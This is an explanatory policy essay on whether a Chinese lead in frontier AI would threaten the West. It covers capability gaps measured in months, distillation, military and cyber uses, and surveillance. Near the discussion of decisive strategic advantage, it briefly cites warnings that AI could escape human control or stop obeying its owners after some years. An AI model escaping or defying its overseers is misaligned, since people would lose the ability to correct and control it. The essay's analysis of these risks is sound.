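# Would Chinese leadership in frontier AI be dangerous, and should the West share knowledge with China?

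## What would it mean for China to lead in frontier AI, and how close is it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026, American companies make these systems, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their closest rivals are the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. People disagree about what would happen if China took the lead.

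One side says that a Chinese lead would endanger the West because the Chinese Communist Party could use the strongest AI to spy on other countries or coerce them. The other side says that China could be a partner, since it has shared important science, including nuclear fusion research, and lets anyone download many of its best AI models. Politicians have taken both positions. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) likened Chinese AI models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later took years and billions of dollars. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* reports that Xi Jinping, at China's main AI conference in July, presented Beijing as the world's benefactor of open-source AI. The committee was arguing for new federal measures and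 Xi was promoting China's standing abroad, so neither statement is strong evidence by itself.

Developers make a frontier model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. Post-training then shapes its abilities and conduct, much of it through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a scorer grades them, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Both stages need compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which comes mainly from advanced chips. The US government tries to limit China's compute through export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or model access abroad.

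A developer can keep its model on company servers and charge for access, as the leading American firms mostly do, or publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Models published this way are called open-weight, and the strongest are now Chinese. In either case, a competitor can ask the model questions and train another model on the answers, a process called distillation that gives the second model some of the first one's abilities.

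### Different things called leading

A country's lead in frontier AI is how much earlier its best systems reach a given level of capability than another country's. Journalists and politicians also call a country the leader when it has more compute, uses AI more widely at home, supplies more of it abroad, or has more robots. A country can be ahead on one of these measures and well behind on another. The United States has a far larger supply of advanced chips than China, but China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field cited in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. In the same survey, American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times the Chinese total, though Chinese state funds make that comparison unreliable.

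Leadership is most clearly split in the supply of models abroad. Software developers use a marketplace called OpenRouter to send requests to hundreds of competing models. In August 2026, seven of its ten busiest models were Chinese, according to a count reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The count was by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, which advocates open models. Yet between May and September 2025, closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models there. The periods differ, and "closed" doesn't quite mean "American", but a country can still carry most of the traffic with cheap models while its rival earns most of the money and keeps the more capable systems.

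Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, thinks this confusion does real damage. Qian argues that when capability tests show China behind, Americans who fear losing the race point instead to its electricity, its engineers or its open-weight downloads, and that they often mistake a stated ambition for an achievement. The criticism is fair as far as frontier capability goes, since installing the most robots does not give a country the best model. But China could pose the danger that the House committee described while remaining half a year behind the frontier, because that danger requires only models that are cheap, good enough and already inside American companies.

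### From the 2017 plan to the argument of 2026

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Its goals were for China to draw level with the most advanced nations by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan predates today's chatbots, and its 2030 goal covers theory, technology and applications, so China could achieve much of it without ever having the most capable model.

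Few people outside the field paid attention to Chinese models until January 2025, when the start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems in writing before answering and cost less than similar American ones. ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026) recalled that stock markets around the world fell. According to Business Today (2026), R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025 on the measure Stanford uses.

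The public argument of 2026 began in April, when the White House said that Chinese developers were distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In July Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released a model called Kimi K3 that came close to the best American ones, and President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models. ABP Live's *China's AI Is Catching Up With the US Faster Than Expected* reported that Beijing called the distillation charge baseless and the threats "technological bullying". Anthropic and OpenAI make the same charge as the White House, but they sell products that compete with the Chinese models. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, has no such interest, and she credited much of Kimi K3's success to the talent, infrastructure and resources that went into it.

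Chinese commentators see the alarm as a pretext. When the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, published a report on the dangers of China's advanced AI, a Chinese journal translated it with a preface warning that talk of such "threats" ultimately serves to lobby for suppressing China. The translation appeared on the business news site Huxiu as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Beijing also has fears about AI. According to ABC News, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that hostile forces could use it against China's political system. He named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of models that make it easier to find and exploit software flaws.

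### Turning test results into months

How far behind is China, then? The most careful answers come from a statistical index that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, maintains. No single test can compare models over several years, because models soon score near 100% on the old tests and early models score near zero on the new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines many tests, or benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on one number for the model, its capability C, and on two numbers for the benchmark, its difficulty d and its slope s:

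expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability grows. Epoch AI fits these numbers for all models and benchmarks at once, so it can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results connect those benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025.

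A gap in points can be converted to months by finding when the best American model had a score similar to a Chinese model's. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored about 145. OpenAI's o3, released that April, scored about 147. That puts the Moonshot model roughly seven months behind, though the estimate is uncertain because the two scores' margins of error overlap. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to about December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, and that every model at the frontier was American.

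For 2026, Epoch AI instead compares open-weight models with closed ones. It found that since January the best open-weight models have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months, or eight index points. Most of the top open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap is a usable proxy for the one between the countries, though it leaves out any Chinese model that its maker keeps closed. The conversion into months is rough, because Epoch AI also found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take about seven months. Faster recent progress at the frontier could explain the difference.

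Official American tests give similar results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Two months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a gap of about six months. These results call for some caution because CAISI works for one of the two competing governments. But it ran the models on its own servers from weights that anyone can download, and most of its tests are public, so a sceptic could repeat much of the work.

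### The rise and fall of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and for a few weeks the estimates above looked out of date. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models for business customers, ranked it third in the world with 57 points, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. Axios published an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that China had caught up. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he thought the gap was down to a couple of weeks.

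By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models, as ABC News explained. Rank depends heavily on who released a model last, and July's ranking overstated Moonshot's position. By late November the gap had grown. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. These scores are not comparable with July's because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in September. The lag of up to nine months in Ahmed's headline is a projection.

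Even in July, the size of the gap depended on the test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) found that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on an estimate of its Epoch score, which put it between two OpenAI models from earlier in the year. The blogger attributed the difference to the first index's weighting. At the time, 58% of the weight went to short coding problems and tasks that models carry out as agents, where Moonshot had done especially well.

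Tests of single skills support this. Kimi K3 ranked first in web-page coding by human preference, but it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics on which some American models came close to 90%, as The Decoder reported. It was well behind in hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Given 41 real flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Hacking skills matter most for national security, and by the end of the summer China's open-weight models had improved in them without catching up. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August,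 matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Some reports give much smaller gaps, as percentages. Stanford's AI Index said the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to Business Today. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, found a 3% gap on a benchmark called LiveBench, where a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model scored 83.4. These figures do not contradict a lag of several months. Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer, and people may like two answers equally even if only one of the models could have solved a harder problem. A 3% difference in scores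 also doesn't measure how long it took to achieve them.

### What the measures leave out

Developers can train models specifically to do well on benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that makers of open-weight models seem to do this more aggressively, in which case its index understates the gap. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a public set of graduate-level science questions and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On an unpublished programming test that CAISI wrote itself, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, had described the model's coding ability as between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Part of the contrast between the two tests may arise because the science questions are too easy to separate good models, but the unpublished test is the better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

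Public rankings also cover only the models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back still stronger systems when Kimi K3 appeared, partly because of legal uncertainty, and adds that longer safety testing may hide another month of the American lead. These are reasonable guesses, but Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. The Artificial Analysis index could also underrate Chinese models because, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it mainly tests English text, so it gives no credit for being better in Chinese.

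A five-month lag, as usually measured, means that China's best models now match what the leader had five months ago. Forecasts of how long China will need to match the leader's current models are usually longer. scaling01 calculated from the trend of Chinese scores that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced, with a plausible range of about nine to 14 months.

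Taken together, the better measurements put China's best public models about four to eight months behind America's during 2026, and probably further behind the systems that American companies had not released. The Center for a New American Security estimated the gap at three to 12 months, according to Huxiu. People disagree about whether that lead is comfortable. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible because he thinks it determines how much pacing they can do, which means deliberately improving AI more slowly than they could so that safety work can keep up. His company would also gain commercially from a bigger lead. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

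## Could a lead in AI give China power over the West?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would leave projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes the passage and objects that Amodei never explains how a better model turns into military domination. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China carries on. His complaint is that the argument skips steps. With the steps put back, it has four premises:

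1. The country that leads in frontier AI gets new capabilities before anyone else.
2. Some of these capabilities make a large difference in war, espionage or industry.
3. The leader can put them to use before its rivals catch up or find a defence.
4. The leader would use them to coerce other countries.

The country that leads in AI gets new capabilities first, almost by definition. But companies build the models, so a government gains power from them only if it can use what its companies make. In the United States that isn't automatic. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports that Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance for the Pentagon. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told the site that the Chinese companies Alibaba and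 Tencent would probably find it harder to refuse, because they operate under significant government oversight and legal obligations.

The other premises are more doubtful, and how doubtful depends on the kind of power at issue.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* is the fullest recent statement of the case. The company published it on 14 May 2026, while President Trump was visiting Beijing. Anthropic expects that by 2028 AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". Its two scenarios differ mainly in how far behind China is when that happens.

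In the first scenario, Washington has tightened its chip controls and made American models harder to distill. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so China does not get the abilities that American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Defenders use the time to repair software that Chinese hackers would otherwise break into. Chinese AI companies sell abroad only to a few autocracies, and the United States has enough leverage to bargain with Beijing over AI and trade.

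In the second scenario, Washington has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China compensates by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Its military hackers get into critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across poorer countries, offering cheap models on older chips, and Beijing gains influence over those that rely on them.

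China doesn't lead in either scenario. Anthropic's introduction mentions Chinese firms overtaking America, but in the second scenario they are a few months behind, roughly where they were in 2026. Most of the harm in that scenario comes from fast adoption and cheap exports. That fits Anthropic's description of a contest on four fronts: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability while the economy changes. The company ranks capability first but thinks China could make up for weaker models by adopting and exporting AI faster. It also says the word "race" is misleading because there is no finish line after which one side has won.

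Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends, since they would hold back competitors that sell similar models for much less. In *Anthropic vs. China*, a Mint columnist wrote that the pressing danger for Anthropic and its peers is to their business models, but also called the fears about China real. An opinion piece in the Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, called the paper self-serving. Other firms have profited from the same fears. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI one worth $249 million, as the idea of a race took hold in Washington. These financial interests are a reason to check Anthropic's claims one at a time, and some are better supported than others.

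### First access to a model that finds software flaws

Anthropic's most concrete example is its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find flaws in software and chain them into an attack without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the CCP would have had first access and could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

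An attacker can exploit a flaw only until the software's maker finds and repairs it. A government that alone has a model of this kind could find many flaws at once, protect the systems it depends on, and use what it knows against everyone else. Its rivals would be looking for the same flaws with slower methods. There appear to be many flaws to find. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as they had in an average month of 2025. Many of those bugs would have been useless to an attacker, but some could have been used to break in.

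Most of Bauschard's criticism doesn't defeat this version of the argument. He asks for a specific gap in what one side can do to the other. His own example of a serious strategic advantage is a Chinese system that can attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems can't detect the attacks, counter them or recover. Hacking also doesn't require new factories or trained brigades. Intelligence agencies already employ hackers, who could start using a better model within days.

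The advantage would be temporary. Mint's columnist put China at most a year behind on these skills. The best open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in hacking this summer, so a Chinese lead of similar size would last about as long. But intruders who get into a network during those months may leave themselves a way back in, so the effects could outlast the lead. The columnist also expects a kind of mutual deterrence, because China depends on software instead of cash for nearly every transaction, and a shutdown would hurt its economy as much as America's. That should discourage an attack on the power grid, but it would do much less to discourage spying, which both countries already do and try to hide.

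China can also do some of this harm without leading in AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) judged that Chinese models can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. It recommends looking at what the models can do as well as how far behind they are. An American lead helps protect systems such as hospital networks only if defenders use it to repair them in time.

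### Getting AI into the armed forces

Anthropic makes a similar claim about weapons. It writes that when a new model gets better at autonomous targeting or at coordinating drone swarms, the government that controls it can field the improvement in "weeks, not years". The Cipher Brief, by contrast, argues that a lead of a few months is militarily meaningless because armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works for the security company Binary Defense, told the site that most programmes get stuck between a prototype and a system that forces trust enough to use. They need clean data, secure computers and clear legal authority, and they have to work with much older equipment. Most military AI also needs an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly cut.

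Anthropic's "weeks" is believable for software that runs on existing computers and much less so for weapons. But slow adoption doesn't make a lead worthless, because the rival's army is slow too. What counts is how long one side has the capability in the field while the other does not:

time alone with the capability = lead + rival's time to field it − leader's time to field it

Suppose China had a six-month lead and the Chinese and American militaries both needed three years to field what the new models could do. After three years, China would have the capability to itself for six months. If the American military needed only two years, it would have the capability six months before China despite starting with the weaker model. With gaps as small as those of 2026, speed of adoption can easily matter more than the lead. Estes similarly says that once models are good enough, a three-month gap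 can disappear if the other side is better at putting AI to use.

Bauschard adds that a country whose AI model scores well on a test still has to find the minerals, make the parts, build the factories and move the finished drones to the war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites work by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe for the related view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and that AI is unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance.

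This is a good reply to Amodei, but it isn't reassuring about China, which is stronger than the United States in manufacturing. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that China's manufacturing and defence industrial base is more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity more than 200 times as large (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). If factories decide wars, China would get more military use out of the same model than the United States would. An American lead in models would then partly compensate for weakness elsewhere, and losing it would do more harm than the Americans' months of delay suggest.

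### What the Chinese military has done with AI

China treats the workings of its newest weapons as a state secret, so outsiders study purchasing notices, patents and academic papers. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published in 2023 and 2024. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises an essay in which they described PLA requests for drone swarms that find and attack targets together, small robots that latch on to enemy satellites, and underwater sensors that might one day track American submarines worldwide. Many of the requests have short deadlines, which suits an army that wants to run cheap experiments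 and see what works.

The PLA also took up commercial models quickly. According to NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot*, the security company Recorded Future found DeepSeek's technology in military procurement records by the end of February 2025, about two months after DeepSeek unveiled a model to rival OpenAI's. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes later examples from the joint House report of November 2026. In a July notice, the PLA sought DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" in a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems. In another July notice, it sought a model to help write medical records. A January notice was for servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

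The committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. They reported that people with ties to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Z.ai's Beijing headquarters, but did not say what the visitors discussed. From these visits they inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Z.ai had a line of contact with the unit. The chairmen were arguing for wider restrictions on Chinese models, so they had a strong reason to publish better evidence if they had it.

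HotNews.ro's *Câini roboți și roiuri de drone cu inteligență artificială*, a Romanian version of the Reuters investigation, notes that Reuters also could not establish whether all the products it had found on paper existed, and that a patent need not describe working technology. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a vehicle that uses DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system could analyse 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, according to The Decoder's *Reuters: Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China’s military research*. Human planners would supposedly need 48 hours, but these figures don't measure the quality of the analysis.

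A second Reuters review, in July 2026, covered more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. According to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, researchers with military ties often distil large American models into small ones. In a 2025 paper, one PLA intelligence unit in Beijing described using OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, to summarise military source code, then training a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run inside military networks. Other researchers shrank image-recognition models to fit on drones that might lose contact with their operators. For such jobs the PLA wants small models it can run on its own equipment, and it can get them without China having the best model in the world.

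The public record is good evidence that the PLA wants, buys and experiments with commercial AI, but weak evidence of what Chinese forces could use in a war. Anthropic's description of DeepSeek models "deployed to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles" goes further than these documents do.

Chinese officers and scholars saw AI as a unique chance to catch up with or surpass the United States, but many also worried that the PLA was behind in fielding it, according to CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, a review of 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022. Political purges since then may have made matters worse. The military press insists that commanders must make the final decision. Jaehwan Lim, who teaches international relations in Japan, counted 45 articles upholding this principle in the army's newspaper in 2018 and 153 in 2025 (*China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders.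 Xi Is Testing That*, 2026). Yet after the purges, by one estimate, only about a fifth of the PLA's key posts have a permanent holder. Officers who fear punishment may also overstate how ready their units are, and a planning system that learns from their reports will repeat the error.

### Leads that grow

A lead of a few months would matter more if it grew by itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals about powerful AI, suggests that a small early lead could compound into a much larger one. The leader has the best AI to help design its next model, and that model helps even more with the one after. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says this feedback has begun, and that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. Anthropic adds that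 compute strengthens the effect, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements.

The gap could widen if AI speeds up the leader's research more than the follower's. Suppose the follower starts six months behind, and AI then doubles the leader's pace of research but raises the follower's by only half. After a year, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at the old pace, and the follower as much as in 18. The gap between their models has doubled, from six months' worth of progress to 12. At its new pace, the follower would need eight months to reach the leader's current level. The gap in time has grown by only a third, so a lead of the same number of months would give a larger advantage than before.

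The years before 2026 give little support to the idea that a lead in AI compounds. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues against the idea that speed now brings lasting dominance, points out that the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. Yet it did not gain a durable lead in capability, partly because followers benefit from falling costs. Running a model for a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, cost $20 in late 2022 and seven cents about two years later. If compounding had already begun, it should also have opened a wider gap than the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI found over this period.

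AI did far less of the research in those years, so we can't be sure from them what will happen next. The American lead did widen in the autumn of 2026, after the acceleration that Amodei describes, but a few releases aren't enough to show whether the lead is compounding or the releases were just well timed.

If leads in AI do compound, for now they compound in America's favour, and the stronger the effect, the harder it should be for China to get ahead. Theft is one way it might. In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that China could build power plants and data centres faster than the United States and steal the rest, either the key algorithms or a finished model that could do AI research. A stolen model would let China start close to the frontier, and compounding could then favour whichever country moved faster.

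### A decisive strategic advantage

Aschenbrenner's larger claim was that countries with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, will completely dominate those without it. Other writers call this a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds a condition, shared by many versions of the idea, that past some point the leader can hold or widen its advantage indefinitely.

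In the essay, Aschenbrenner argues that billions of automated scientists would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a two-year lead in superintelligence would become a lead of over 20 years in weapons. He thinks the Gulf War of 1991 showed how much such a lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology some 20 to 30 years better. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He adds that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improved itself fast enough.

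But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both have them. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it stopped a nuclear power from credibly threatening to strike back. Aschenbrenner thinks it would, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage warheads, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

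*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can coerce its rivals in many ways but still has to fear their nuclear warheads, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it no longer has to fear them. A monopoly is far harder to reach because the leader would have to disable nearly all of a rival's warheads at almost the same moment, and be confident enough of success to risk its own cities. It would also have to deploy undersea sensors and interceptors before the rival noticed and responded. The PLA's underwater sensors are a step in that direction, but the CSET researchers describe worldwide tracking of American submarines as a long-term goal.

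So a Chinese lead as large as America's in 2026 would not, by itself, give China a decisive strategic advantage. For that, China would need superintelligence, either a longer lead or a very sudden acceleration, and industry that could build the new weapons nearly as fast as AI designed them. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a lead large enough for this would be hard to get. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress. The possibility deserves more attention than when he wrote, because AI is now speeding up AI research, but it is still a forecast that goes several steps beyond anything anyone has measured.

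Politicians have dropped most of these conditions. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026. He also suggested that America's large defence budget would then fail to protect it, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He was speaking at an event held by Breitbart News, a right-wing outlet, and his remarks seemed to target Americans who oppose data centres near their homes. Star-Telegram's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans* reported that in April he had put the American lead at three to six months. If a lead of that size made nothing else matter, China's army would already be irrelevant, and the Pentagon plainly doesn't think it is. Bessent did speak of China "pulling away", which would be different, but he didn't say how far or by what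 means.

Bauschard also asks why a government would still control AI if AI could overwhelm every other kind of power. Amodei warns in the same essay that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes that AI will obey the state that built it. The two fears are compatible, since AI might obey its owners for some years and then stop, or obey in one country and not in another. But longer-lasting dominance requires more powerful AI to stay obedient for longer.

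Rivals would also react before the advantage was complete. *Superintelligence Strategy* and *Against racing to AGI* both predict that a state that fears being left behind would consider sabotage or even military strikes. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes this as a fear of "trampling", in which a country with overwhelming AI uses it to threaten another's survival. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. He concludes that a huge American lead could make Beijing think it had to act soon or lose its chance. Washington would face the same temptation if China were about to pull away. The months before either country gained a decisive advantage might therefore be more dangerous than a long period in which the two were nearly level.

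### Would China use a lead to coerce others?

A threat depends on intentions as well as capability, and the evidence about intentions is thinner. Aschenbrenner, after listing the CCP's record of repression and its designs on Taiwan, writes that he doesn't know what it intends. Chhabra was more certain, telling the senators that the CCP wants control of the most critical technologies and supply chains and does not seek coexistence. As evidence he cited the "dual circulation" policy, which he described as making China independent of foreign supplies while making other countries dependent on Chinese ones. He also accused Beijing of rationing the licences that Americans need to buy its rare earths, the metals used in magnets and much electronics.

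Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, blamed Washington, though he was not speaking for the government. He said in September that China pursues AI leadership because it "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He also said that China's control of rare earths would deny the United States any chance to use AI for evil. Gao and Chhabra disagree about who the aggressor is, but they agree that China can use other countries' dependence on its exports as leverage.

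Countries outside the contest have reason to distrust both accounts. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the zero-sum view of the race largely to American policymakers and think tanks, who assume that whoever first builds something like human-level AI will use it for strategic gain. Washington and Beijing can make that assumption about each other equally easily, and it can justify almost any measure against a rival.

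China could misuse a lead in AI even if it had no plan for world domination. Anthropic says that the CCP already hacks companies and governments around the world and uses AI for surveillance and censorship at home. Better models would make the hacking cheaper and harder to stop, and the CCP would have little reason to hold back from something it already does. It is less certain that China would make open threats, because these invite retaliation, including against the exports that give it much of its leverage. The first effect of a modest Chinese lead would most likely be more break-ins to foreign networks, many of which the victims would discover late or never.

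## Would a Chinese lead be worse for freedom than an American one?

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out repression. Somebody has to read the letters, follow the suspects and make the arrests, and if enough of these people refuse, the ruler can fall. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Capable AI could remove this limit on power. If software watches the citizens, and machines one day police them, a government needs far fewer people to cooperate.

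This is the main reason to think a Chinese lead in AI would be bad for freedom, but people draw different conclusions from it. Some fear that Chinese citizens would become less free. Others fear for people outside China, or think AI could make authoritarian rule permanent. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others, and some depend much more on which country is ahead.

### Replacing the people who do the watching

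So far AI has saved governments labour mainly in surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that states watched their citizens long before AI, but that AI dramatically cuts the money and labour this takes. Suppose, for a rough estimate, that a government wants to read everything a million people write, at 1,000 words each per day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the job needs more than 8,000 full-time readers. At the late-2024 price of seven cents per million tokens, a language model could read it all for about $90 a day, though it would make mistakes, as human readers would.

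Cameras used to have the same problem, because somebody had to look through the footage. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) describes a leaked police platform from Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing, that tracks foreigners. The platform appears to be a demo, but it contains real people's data. It had recorded a former correspondent of the British newspaper The Telegraph 78 times at one intersection and included a graph of her relationships for identifying her associates.

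Such records also let the police trace people after the fact. Russian police used surveillance footage to identify a pensioner who had written "No to War" on buildings, and he received three years of restricted freedom. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) argues that a state has less need to show force once citizens know it can identify them afterwards.

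Governments still rely on people to make arrests and guard prisons. AI would have to take over much of that work too before a ruler could ignore a refusal like the one in Leipzig.

### The record inside China

The CCP has restricted freedom most severely in Xinjiang, in western China. From 2017, the authorities there held perhaps a million Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim groups in camps. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government says the camps were vocational training centres meant to prevent terrorism, and that everyone in them has graduated.

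Technology helped police in Xinjiang decide whom to suspect. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used there and found that the system flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity, then prompted officials to investigate them. Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026) describes how facial recognition and location tracking were combined with "grid management", in which local officials each watch over a small area. The regional government also hired tens of thousands of extra police. Xinjiang is strong evidence that the CCP will use AI for repression on a huge scale, but it doesn't show that AI can replace the police and officials involved.

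Elsewhere in China, surveillance is less harsh but covers nearly everyone. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) describes a network that had 176 million cameras by 2017 and a database with the face of every adult citizen. It cites research finding that digital surveillance lets the Communist Party repress dissidents and spend less on public services.

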